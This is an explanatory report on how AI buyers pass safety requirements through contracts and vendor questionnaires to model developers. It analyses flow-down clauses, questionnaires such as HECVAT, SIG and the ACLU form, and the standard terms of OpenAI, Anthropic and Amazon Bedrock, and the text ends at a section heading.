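# AI safety requirements in procurement contracts and vendor questionnaires, 2024–2026

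## How a buyer's requirement can reach the company that trained the model

An organisation buying an AI product has two main chances to ask for safety. Before signing, it can send a vendor questionnaire, which the vendor answers about itself. At signing, it can write duties into the contract. Between 2024 and 2026, companies, banks, cities and national governments used both to ask for testing, limits on the use of their data, and incident notice, a duty to tell the buyer within a set time that something has gone wrong. A few also asked for safe behaviour from the model itself. In one dispute with the developer Anthropic, however, the US Defense Department, as the buyer, wanted fewer safety limits.

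Many of these requirements are difficult to meet because the vendor that signs the contract with the buyer often did not train the model in its product. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did, and it may not know the buyer exists. The vendor can keep a promise about how it stores files, but it may have no power to keep one about what the model will refuse to do.

### The chain and its documents

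Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe a network in which "upstream" organisations supply what "downstream" organisations need for their AI work. They used a language model to extract the links from more than 13,000 public documents. Several links show OpenAI's models reaching customers by different routes. OpenAI serves them through Google Cloud, IBM rents them when its clients' applications need a larger model, and ByteDance obtained access through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Public documents omit private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, so a buyer cannot rely on the map to identify the suppliers behind a particular product.

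The chain from buyer to model developer often runs through a vendor and a cloud reseller. It can be shorter if a large buyer deals directly with the developer or the cloud company trains its own models. Different documents govern different links in the chain.

| Document | Who is party to it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor questionnaire | The vendor answers the buyer before signing | Facts about the vendor's security, data handling and finances |
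| Master agreement | Buyer and vendor | Price, liability, audit rights, termination |
| Data-processing terms | Buyer and vendor, then the vendor and each supplier that handles the data | Permitted purposes, deletion, security, breach notice |
| Cloud and model terms | Vendor and reseller, reseller and developer | Access to the model, and the right to change or withdraw it |
| Usage policy | The developer writes it; firms downstream accept it | What customers may not use the model for |

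A developer's usage policy passes down the chain to the buyer, but a buyer's requirement has to travel up it. Beyond the vendor, each link is a separate contract to which the buyer is not a party. Buyers usually extend the requirement with a flow-down clause, which obliges the vendor to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. (Contract lawyers picture those suppliers below the vendor, while supply-chain researchers place them upstream.) Holland & Hart's *AI Vendor Risk*, a law firm's guide to checking suppliers, includes flow-down among the established parts of a vendor-risk programme, alongside questionnaires, security terms and audit rights.

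One purchase can involve half a dozen documents, and the order of precedence determines which one applies if they contradict each other. Suppose a master agreement guarantees thirty days' warning before the model changes, while the vendor's online terms allow changes at any time. If the online terms rank higher, the vendor can change the model without warning. The duty to tell the buyer when someone alters, replaces or retires a model is called a change notice. Buyers who lack the staff to draft such terms can start from model clauses, which are template contract terms that a public body publishes for others to copy.

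Low-cost purchases, subscriptions and donations can bring AI features into public institutions without triggering a review, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines early-warning systems for students. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, points out that adding an AI feature to a service the buyer already has does not necessarily reopen the existing contract.

### Five classes of requirement

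Buyers' requirements fall into five classes, which differ mainly in who has to act on them.

Data protection is the most familiar requirement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "no-train" clause, which bars the provider from training its models on the customer's data. If the data reaches the developer, the developer has to comply too, but it can do so by changing how it stores and reuses data, without changing the model's behaviour.

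Security and uptime requirements cover encryption, access controls and service availability. A typical term requires the vendor to report a breach early enough for the buyer to meet its own legal deadline, which is 72 hours under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Much of this work takes place in the systems of the vendor and its cloud provider.

Responsibility for accuracy and bias is less clear. The buyer of a hiring tool might require a test of whether it scores equally qualified men and women differently. But the employer, the vendor and the vendor's suppliers each see only part of the system. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that each can therefore claim compliance even when the combined product discriminates.

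The next class of requirements concerns the model's testing and behaviour. Before accepting a new version, a buyer might demand the results of red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The vendor can red-team its own product, but for the underlying model it may have little to offer beyond the system card, the developer's report on the model's training, tests, risks and safeguards.

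Severe risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as from AI help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Only the developer can withhold a model, but a buyer could require it to do so if the model's safeguards against weapons advice fail an outside test. Most of the people such a rule would protect are neither the buyer nor its customers, so the buyer has little commercial reason to ask for it, and general advice to buyers reflects this. Holland & Hart's list of new AI risks includes copyright, bias, wrong answers and dependence on a few developers, but not severe risk. Cleary Gottlieb does warn company boards that AI agents can now carry out complex cyberattacks on their own, but the remedy it proposes is to stop agents from bypassing the company's own security controls.

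### Two precedents from privacy and security

Arguments that buyers can influence suppliers usually start with how much the buyers spend. The US federal government buys nearly $700 billion of goods and services a year, and *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) says this gives it "tremendous influence over suppliers". Better evidence comes from two fields in which suppliers already pass buyers' requirements on to their own suppliers.

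Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, needs a contract with any processor, a firm that handles the data on its behalf. The processor must allow audits. If it engages another firm as a sub-processor, it must impose "the same data protection obligations" on that firm, and UK law keeps the same wording in its chapter *Controller and processor*. The first processor also stays fully liable to the controller for the sub-processor's performance, as Perkins Coie's *GDPR Article 28 Checklist* explains, so it has a financial reason to monitor the sub-processor. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) supplies standard contract wording that the parties can use.

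In July 2024, the Danish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose opinions harmonise how national regulators read the GDPR, how closely a controller must check its chain of processors. The board concluded in its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain available at all times. The controller should also verify that each processor offers sufficient guarantees, and check more thoroughly where the risk to people is high, but it has no duty to ask systematically for the contracts further down the chain. In some cases, then, a buyer can comply without reading the contract on which its data's protection depends. Article 28 is also a favourable example, because the GDPR places duties directly on processors and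 so protection does not depend on the contract alone.

Security audits spread more through customer demand. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a service company's controls over its systems. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lists the possible subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In the fuller "type 2" version, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period. The vendor pays for one examination and shows the report to many customers, so each customer doesn't have to carry out its own inspection. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says these reports play "a critical role in third-party risk management".

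The weak point for AI is that a vendor relying on another company's services may choose to "carve out" that company's controls from the SOC 2 examination. An AI vendor could therefore hold a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover the model developer's controls. The quality of the audits is also in question. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the compliance firm Delve of letting audit conclusions precede the audits. Delve denies the claims.

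Both precedents suggest that a requirement spreads when many buyers ask for it in the same form and someone other than the vendor can check it. But both concern how data is handled and systems are run, so they are of little use to a buyer who wants to know whether a model will help someone do something dangerous.

### Buying as a way of making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, make a case for procurement that does not depend on the buyer's size. They argue that a government agency that buys a machine-learning system also buys policy. Unless the agency decides what the system predicts, what data it learns from, and whether it is worse to flag a person wrongly or to clear one wrongly, the vendor will.

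Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Eric Loomis challenged its use up to the state's Supreme Court, but none of the courts could establish how the software took account of gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about it. They also cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and details of its development. Procurement law focuses on price, fair bidding and competition, and generally lets only losing bidders challenge a purchase. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to adopt such systems the way they adopt rules, with expert reasoning on the record and public participation.

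Contracts signed since then suggest that few agencies work this way. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, transparency 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%. The last three shares are low, although one strong clause in a long contract would barely raise them.

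The main objection is that buyers are the wrong people to regulate AI. Sanchez Graells (2024), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, calls the UK's reliance on "regulation by contract" a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible, confident but incorrect answer. Orla Lynskey's December 2024 review for Jotwell highlights two problems the article identifies. A procurement team is poorly placed to discipline its own organisation as well as the vendor, because it works for the department that wants the system. Where official guidance is thin, the vendor also ends up setting rules that the public body is supposed to write, because it decides what "fair" or "safe" means in technical terms, drawing on industry standards or its own preferences. Sanchez Graells would give the task of regulation to an independent authority.

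*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) adds that such agreements, unlike statutes, bind only the parties who signed them. The objection is strongest against vague requirements, because a vendor has far less room to reinterpret a thirty-day notice period than a duty to be "responsible". Mulligan and Bamberger's starting point still holds, because a buyer who asks for nothing gets whatever policy the vendor built in.

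### Three conditions for a requirement to travel

A requirement can reach the model developer only if the buyer has leverage, someone can observe compliance, and the firms in between can pass the requirement on.

A large AI provider usually has more leverage than its customers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that such a provider depends only a little on each customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for essential functions, so the provider can offer contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A very large buyer may have more influence. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Defense Department's requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems. But even the US government may weaken its position by buying under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which speeds up the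 purchase of commercial products by treating the government as just another customer. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that makes Part 12 a poor way to compel a developer to disclose how it trained its model.

Many vendors build on the same few models, so a developer has little reason to accommodate any one vendor. If it does change the shared model, the change can reach customers who never asked for it.

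A firm can often see only a step or two along its own supply chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user: a supplier keeps it confidential, a supplier does not know that it has created the risk, or the risk appears only when several companies' technologies interact in use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a methodologically sound audit of a bought model can still be out of date, because the provider controls the model and can change it unobserved. Unless the provider gives notice of changes, a buyer cannot know whether last year's test results still apply to the product.

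Whether a vendor can pass the duty on depends on contracts the buyer did not write. A vendor may sign a flow-down clause and then find that its cloud company will not negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers commonly reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will. Tillipman notes that when a developer's model sits inside another contractor's platform, the relevant rights may be spread across several agreements with different remedies. The EU's AI Act provides for voluntary template contract terms between model developers and the firms that build on their models, which could help, but the Commission's AI Office had not published them when *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) appeared in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that a contract can divide tasks and liability between the parties but cannot change the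 role the Act assigns to each. A vendor that cannot pass a duty on still has to meet it, and may owe the buyer money if the model does not behave as required, while the developer changes nothing.

### The four-step test

Four questions, taken in order, establish how far a requirement got.

1. **Did the buyer ask for safety?** The evidence is a questionnaire, a tender document or a draft clause.
2. **Did the vendor agree?** This takes a signed term, read together with the order of precedence.
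3. **Did the duty reach the model developer?** The developer must have accepted it, in its own contract or in some other documented way.
4. **Did the developer change its conduct?** This is the hardest to prove, since the developer may have planned the same step anyway.

In a hypothetical purchase, a hospital group buys a tool that drafts discharge letters. The vendor, a small software firm, uses a cloud reseller to rent a language model that another company trained. The hospital group makes three demands in its questionnaire: nobody may train on patient data, the hospital group must get thirty days' notice before the model changes, and the model's developer must red-team it for dangerous medical advice and share the results. All three demands pass the first step.

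In the negotiation, the vendor accepts the training ban and the notice period. For red teaming, it links to the developer's system card but makes no contractual promise, so that demand fails at the second step regardless of the system card's quality.

The training ban gets further. The reseller's data terms already contain one, and the developer has accepted it. But the developer adopted that rule for all its business customers two years earlier, possibly because of pressure from earlier buyers. The hospital has the protection it wanted, but its purchase changed nothing at the fourth step.

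The notice period fails at the third step because the vendor has promised the hospital thirty days' notice of changes, but the reseller promises only to announce them on a web page on the day they happen. When the developer replaces the model, the hospital's discharge letters start coming from one that nobody there has tested, though the hospital may have a claim against the vendor for breach of contract.

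## What vendor questionnaires ask about AI, and what the answers are worth

The hospital group in the example above wrote its own questions, but many buyers start from someone else's list. US universities share the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation, sells the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) to companies in many industries. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms exchange warnings about cyberattacks, published a workbook for buyers of generative AI in February 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, published the questionnaire it wrote for its own purchases.

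### From the blank form to the score

The HECVAT is a free spreadsheet, and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* advises universities to get a completed copy before they buy. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains that a vendor can send the same file to every customer, because the answers describe the product and don't depend on which campus is buying it. Several of the vendor's staff may need to help answer the questions, which range from server infrastructure to accessibility for disabled users.

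The vendor starts with eight gateway questions, which determine the sections it must complete. One is whether the product has AI features or will get them within 12 months. LiquidFiles, which sells software that customers run on their own servers, answers no, and its published response marks every question in the AI section as not applicable. That is reasonable for a product without AI, but the university is relying on the vendor's word that the section doesn't apply. If the vendor's plans change, the old answer may circulate until the next update, which EDUCAUSE expects at least once a year.

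Vendors attach evidence to their answers. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* says that most universities accept a recent SOC 2 type 2 report as an outside review. Such a report may leave out the model developer's controls, however. Wolfia's *What AI risk assessments do you perform?* lists the AI evidence reviewers expect, including a completed risk assessment for a feature already on sale and an assessment of the model's supplier. Wolfia sells software that drafts questionnaire answers, so it benefits if the task looks demanding.

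The spreadsheet then produces a score. HECVAT Pro's *ML Model Defense Mechanisms*, part of an independent guide to the questions, gives a weight of 10 out of 10 to whether the vendor has defended its model against manipulation. The guide gives a weight of 5 each to whether customers' input influences the model and whether the vendor can switch off AI features in an emergency. The university can override these weights and mark some items as non-negotiable, and the score is not final until its staff have compared the answers with its policies. FS-ISAC leaves even more to the buyer, as its workbook produces no risk rating because banks differ in size and in how much risk they accept.

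A poor answer usually delays the vendor. Wolfia describes a returned HECVAT as a list of things to fix, and a vendor that answers "no" to an AI question has to explain what it does instead. *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, another seller of assessment software, warns that vendors without documents on AI governance, privacy or accessibility may face delay or disqualification. Some universities make the form a condition of sale. UMass, for instance, requires a HECVAT from every supplier of AI or machine-learning products.

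How much a university can demand from a vendor depends on how much the vendor wants its business. EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education*, which draws on interviews with chief information officers, other IT leaders and procurement staff, describes a technology chief who moved from a prestigious research university to a lesser-known college. Vendors gave her special deals at the university because they liked to advertise the connection, but she has nothing comparable to offer them at the college.

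### What the shared lists cover

AI is a recent addition to lists that security staff built for other purposes. Shared Assessments' *Guide To Risk Domains* describes 19 domains for assessing a supplier, none of them AI. Mitratech's *SIG 2024* reports that the 2024 edition of the SIG added AI and supply-chain risk. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* now lists 21 domains, and most of the others concern security and operations, such as network security, access control and building security.

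The 2026 edition of the SIG, released in September 2025, added no domains but tied the AI questions to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* says this lets buyers examine a supplier's practices for fairness, transparency and accountability, from data collection through training to monitoring. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* adds that buyers had often relied on ad hoc AI questions before. Mitratech sells the SIG as part of its software, but the claim is plausible, and common wording makes answers from different vendors easier to compare. However, a management standard deals with procedures, so a vendor can have an orderly process for approving models and still approve one that gives dangerous advice.

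Shared Assessments sells the question text under a $7,000-a-year corporate licence, so the public has to judge the AI domain from descriptions like these. More is known about the HECVAT. SaltyCloud counts 321 questions in version 4, which EDUCAUSE released in February 2025. Of these, 32 are about AI and 69 about privacy.

The AI questions cover governance and engineering. A vendor has to say whether it follows a formal framework for managing AI risk, whether it uses customers' queries and uploads to tune its model, and whether it can remove sensitive data from training sets. Vendors of language models also describe what the model may do without a person's approval, which other software it can operate, and how they limit its privileges. These last questions matter directly for safety because a model with few privileges does less damage when it misbehaves. A vendor can set these limits without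 the model developer's help because it controls how its product connects the model to other systems.

FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) starts with the bank, which rates its own planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, including its use of confidential data and its ability to keep operating if the product fails. The highest rating in any area determines the length of the vendor's questionnaire. For a research or teaching experiment, the vendor answers a basic list of questions, including which underlying model the product uses. If the bank puts confidential data into prompts, the rating rises to level 2, and the vendor must also answer questions about validating the model. Questions about change management are added only at level 3, for uses such as writing to customers or running critical processes.

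This saves work on minor purchases, and a bank can move any question to another level. With the default settings, though, a bank could feed confidential data into a model without asking how the vendor handles changes to the model. The ratings also depend entirely on the bank's circumstances, so the same model can lead to any of the three lists, and a more dangerous model does not lead to a longer one.

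Buyers can use these lists to learn who else is in the supply chain, so they at least know whose system card to read. FS-ISAC has a category for the vendor's own suppliers, and universities ask vendors to disclose the risks of outside AI providers. The Teacher Retirement System of Texas' *Artificial Intelligence Assessment Form (AIAF)* has vendors describe any third- or fourth-party technology in their AI.

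### The ACLU's 53 questions

The October 2025 edition of the ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* has 53 numbered questions. It supplements the organisation's ordinary security and privacy reviews, and vendors fill it in only if their product contains generative AI that the customer cannot fully turn off. For each question, vendors tick yes, no or not applicable, add comments and identify their supporting evidence. The totals below count each question once, by its main subject.

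| Class of requirement | Questions | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 11 | Whether vendor staff can read users' prompts |
| Security and uptime | 4 | Whether the customer can export activity logs for an audit |
| Accuracy and bias | 13 | Who tested the system for bias, and with what data |
| Testing and behaviour of the model | 5 | Red teaming, filters on harmful output |
| Severe risk | 0 | None |
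| Outside the five classes | 20 | Origin of training data, copyright, environmental impact |

Some questions fit more than one row. For example, a question about tests for "biased, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content" counts here under bias but partly concerns the model's behaviour. Moving it would not change the overall pattern. The low number for security is a little misleading, because the ACLU covers security in a separate review.

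The large last row reflects the ACLU's own concerns. Eleven of those 20 questions deal with where the training data came from and the rights of the people who made it, including the working conditions of those who labelled it. Four deal with environmental impact, and they are the only questions the ACLU added to its June 2025 version. The remaining five ask generally about the product and its documentation. A buyer can evidently add any question it likes, but answers are harder to get, since a vendor that rents its model is unlikely to know who labelled the data. The ACLU accepts an explanation of why the information is unavailable, so a vendor can answer in full by saying that its supplier does not publish it.

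Two questions cover red teaming. One is whether the system has undergone "red teaming, penetration testing, or adversarial testing specific to its generative AI features". Because of the "or", a vendor that hired someone to break into its chatbot's database could answer yes without testing what the chatbot tells people. The other is more demanding because it requests copies of several kinds of analysis, including red teaming, or the reason there are none. With a copy, the ACLU could see what the testers tried and whether they tested the vendor's product or only the developer's model.

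Two other questions on the form come closest to the four-step test. The ACLU asks about the vendor's conduct, specifically whether each bias or fairness evaluation led to "changes, updates, or decommissioning". It also asks whether it could request additional bias, fairness or safety evaluations, and how long they would take. A vendor that agreed would give the ACLU some influence over future testing, though the vendor could probably test only its own product.

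Only one of the 53 questions seeks a promise in the contract, namely whether the vendor can provide "contractual guarantees" that it will not train on the ACLU's data without consent. The rest collect information, and good answers to all of them would not by themselves prevent the vendor from changing its practices later.

### Severe risk is missing from the other lists too

FS-ISAC sorts its questions into seven categories: general information, data privacy, model training and validation, information security, technical integration, the vendor's suppliers, and legal compliance. No category is dedicated to misuse of the model or to dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help build weapons. SaltyCloud's topic-by-topic account of the HECVAT and Shared Assessments' public descriptions of the SIG do not mention these subjects either, although only a licence holder can check the SIG questions.

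The same goes for safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The HECVAT does ask about risk frameworks, drawing on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, but its question is whether the vendor manages the risks of its own product in an organised way. A software firm can answer yes without knowing whether the developer of the model it uses would ever withhold a model for safety reasons.

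A buyer may still receive this kind of evidence without requesting it. The ACLU asks vendors for a copy of the system card, if there is one, and a developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons may report the results there. But the ACLU's form doesn't require the vendor to respond to those results, and attaching the system card fully answers the question even if the results are worrying.

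Newer questionnaires have so far added more about operations. ProcessUnity, which maintains another shared questionnaire, introduced an AI domain with eight controls in March 2026. One control covers whether the vendor logs every version of its model and documents the changes. Those records would help the hospital group find out later which model wrote its discharge letters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) followed in June and covers subjects including governance, security, privacy and resilience.

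### How many buyers ask

Published questionnaires show what a careful buyer could ask, but surveys suggest that many buyers do much less. In September 2025, Ethisphere, a business ethics advisory company, worked with the reporting-software firm SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine to survey 136 organisations. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, a secondary summary of the results, reports that 85% of ethics and compliance teams lacked adequate AI safeguards for vendors, although 84% were directly responsible for managing vendor risk. Only 15% had AI clauses in their vendor codes of conduct, and only 14% had audited at least half of their vendors.

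These second-hand figures are a rough guide at best. The 32,000 data points cited in the summary amount to about 235 per organisation and do not increase the number of organisations sampled. Two compliance teams could easily disagree about what counts as "adequate". The figures on clauses and audits are more reliable because they describe things a team can count. But security or procurement staff often run the questionnaires, so a company with no AI clause in its vendor code may still ask about AI in some other form.

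SaltyCloud reports that 63% of universities have no formal process for managing the risks of outside suppliers, and that 63% also have procurement processes that take account of AI products or will do so. It gives no sample for either number, and the second combines universities that already check AI products with those that only plan to.

UpGuard, a security company, collected vendors' privacy notices and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify them. About 40% of the vendors used AI in ways that might involve personal data, and about 20% of those trained their models on users' input by default. Like questionnaire answers, privacy notices are written by the vendors themselves, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. Still, the result suggests that it is worth asking vendors whether they train on customers' data, since some would have to say yes.

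### Whether anyone can check the answers

The main objection to questionnaires is that vendors assess themselves. They want the sale, and the buyer often can't test their answers. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says that training a large model is so expensive that most organisations acquire one from somebody else, with little or no way of determining its risks. This applies to vendors as well as buyers, so even an honest vendor may pass on a developer's description of how it tested a model without being able to confirm any of it.

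The wording of a question can make the answer less informative. Risk Ledger's public guidance, *Has your organisation conducted a regulatory compliance and security risk assessment* (2024), tells vendors to answer yes if they have "conducted and documented" an assessment of each AI service, and suggests that the assessment consider accuracy, bias and abuse. But a "yes" establishes only that a document exists, and a vendor can give that answer even if the assessment found serious faults.

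Answers also go out of date. EDUCAUSE and its partners ran a central index of completed HECVATs, which spared universities repeated requests for the same file, but closed it on 31 July 2025 because many of the files were too old. For AI products, answers updated yearly may also miss several model changes.

Automation also creates a risk that nobody gives the answers much thought. Wolfia's software drafts them from a vendor's existing documents. For reviewers, EDUCAUSE (2026) offered an August session on using generative AI to analyse completed HECVATs and suggest follow-up questions. The session was also meant to cover the limits of this approach and which decisions people should keep. Automation could give reviewers more time to pursue doubtful answers, but it could also mean that one program summarises what another wrote and no one on either side checks whether the vendor did the test.

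The objection is weaker for answers that the buyer can test. A university can try the switch that turns off an AI feature, export a log and check its contents, or compare the vendor's answer on training data with its privacy notice. LiquidFiles links most of its answers to documentation and publishes outside security scans, and it encourages reviewers to follow the links "rather than accept bare assertions". A buyer can also red-team the finished product through its ordinary interface, but it cannot inspect the developer's training data that way or find out which tests were run and not published.

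Outside certification fills part of the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell buyers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps that matter to their own use. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, offers an AI certification whose requirements include reviewing the model card (a developer's short description of a model) and telling AI providers what security the organisation expects of them. An assessor who checks these things gives the buyer better evidence than a ticked box, provided that the assessor is independent, which the whistleblower in the Delve case disputed. The HITRUST certificate covers only security, so buyers must still take the model's behaviour largely on trust.

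Defenders of questionnaires reply that an answer nobody can check today may still make the vendor liable if it turns out to be false. In English law, a buyer who signed because of a false statement of fact can claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, unless the vendor proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. US law varies by state, but a fraud claim generally requires that the vendor knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and that the buyer was justified in relying on it.

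A questionnaire's administrative features matter because they can help the buyer use the answers as evidence. The ACLU's form records the date and the respondent's name and role. The SIG lets users lock answers once the vendor has finished, and FS-ISAC recommends saving the result as a "point-in-time due diligence record". If a vendor answered yes to red teaming but had done none, the buyer would have a dated statement to show a court. The possibility of a court case may also lead the vendor's lawyers to read the answers before the sales team sends them, which is probably the more common benefit.

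A misrepresentation claim works best when the vendor's answer was a plain factual statement about its own past. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. A vendor that accurately repeats a developer's statement, and attributes it to the developer, may have misrepresented nothing even if the statement is wrong. An answer that was true at signing does not become a misrepresentation because the developer replaces the model a month later. Many contracts also include a clause in which the buyer confirms that it has not relied on anything outside the contract. Such a clause can defeat a misrepresentation claim, although English courts will enforce it only if it is reasonable. Even a successful claim normally gets the buyer only money, after the harm has happened.

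A buyer can avoid much of this by writing the important answers into the contract as warranties (promises that a stated fact is true) and adding a duty to report any change. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics is a step towards this. State agencies complete its questions on model transparency, bias testing, security and training data during procurement, and the results inform the contract's requirements. An answer that becomes a signed term passes the second step of the four-step test. The vendor then has to decide whether it can safely guarantee the behaviour of a model it rents, which depends on what the developer has promised in its own terms.

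## What model developers' standard contracts promise their customers

Most customers of a model developer accept its standard business terms, which anyone can read online. The "customer" in these terms is whoever signs with the developer, whether a bank buying directly or the small software firm that sold the hospital group its letter-drafting tool.

The table compares OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the terms for using Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform that offers other companies' models. A new version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online terms, quotes the same clauses on service changes and excluded damages from the new version in its *OpenAI Business Terms*. Its automated summary reports the same liability cap.

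| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Claude through Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Barred | Barred |
| Retention | Deletes content within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | Destroys confidential data on request, with exceptions, but keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models | AWS keeps all Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days |
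| Security-incident notice | Within 72 hours for personal-data breaches, in the addendum for US agencies | Left to a separate data-processing addendum | Left to Anthropic's addendum |
| Uptime | No commitment in the main agreement | No commitment in the main terms | AWS credits charges for periods when a service was unavailable |
| Warranties | The service will match its documentation | None on quality | None on quality from Anthropic |
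| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Same as Anthropic's |
| Indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Same as Anthropic's |
| Audit rights | Copy of the latest security audit reports, once a year | None in the main terms | None in Anthropic's main terms |
| Notice of model changes | Email if an update materially reduces functionality | None | None in Anthropic's terms |
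| Safety testing or model behaviour | None | None | None |

Google sells its Gemini models as part of Google Cloud, under a general cloud agreement and service-specific terms, so its promises are harder to list row by row. Google also needs customers' permission or instruction to train on their data. An automated report by SaaSGuard (2026) quotes a clause that lets Google log prompts for review when its tools detect possible abuse.

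### Data and security

The training ban covers both what the customer sends to the model and what the model returns, but it binds only the developer. The software firm could still train its own model on the hospital's letters if its contract with the hospital allowed that.

A contract that bars a developer from training on customers' data may still let the developer keep it. OpenAI can use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Anthropic no longer offers "zero data retention" for its most capable models. Under that arrangement, the developer stores nothing once the model has answered. Customers who qualify can still use older Claude models on those terms.

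The data-processing addendum to OpenAI's contract for US agencies requires notice only of breaches, which it defines as security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. If a model began giving dangerous medical advice without leaking anything, the addendum's notice clause would not require OpenAI to report it.

OpenAI's audit rights do not let a customer examine how it tested a model. Its reports come from an independent auditor and cover security policies and controls. Where data-protection law requires it, the agencies' addendum also allows one inspection a year, at the customer's expense, of how OpenAI handles personal data.

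### When the model gives a harmful answer

The closest thing to a promise about the model is OpenAI's warranty that its service will match its documentation "in all material respects". The agreement defines documentation as whatever OpenAI gives the customer or publishes, so a customer could argue that it includes the system card. But a system card mostly reports past test results. If it reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in testing, the model can still answer one without contradicting the card. Anthropic provides its service "as is". Both companies leave the customer to judge whether an answer is accurate and suitable.

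If the software firm paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past year, the liability cap normally limits what it can recover to $60,000, even if it owes the hospital $2 million. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, while Anthropic lifts it only for indemnities. Such caps are common in software contracts. Common Paper, which publishes contract templates, reports that 96% of agreements for software sold as an online service (SaaS) set the general cap equal to the fees. Its sample may be more uniform than the market because the agreements use templates.

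An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages if a third party sues them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one for intellectual-property claims, and Google Cloud covers claims about its training data as well as its models' output, but none of the three indemnities covers an injured patient's claim.

OpenAI's customers must also indemnify it against claims related to applications they build on its models. If a patient sued OpenAI over a badly drafted discharge letter, the software firm might have to pay, and the cap would not limit the amount. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, mainly for claims about the customer's own data or uses that break Anthropic's rules.

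Most of the safety duties in these contracts fall on the customer. OpenAI's customers may not bypass its safety measures, and under its *Service Terms* they lose the indemnity for the model's output if they disabled or ignored its safety features. ConductAtlas reports that since September 2026, users of OpenAI's Dots agents have had to set limits for the agents, monitor them and take responsibility for their transactions. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that in October Google extended its list of forbidden uses to AI agents. These rules may well prevent harm, but they don't cover the developer's own conduct.

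Customers have the least protection with the newest features. Anthropic caps its liability for beta services at the lower of $1,000 and the past year's fees, and OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services.

### Changes to the model, the contract and published policies

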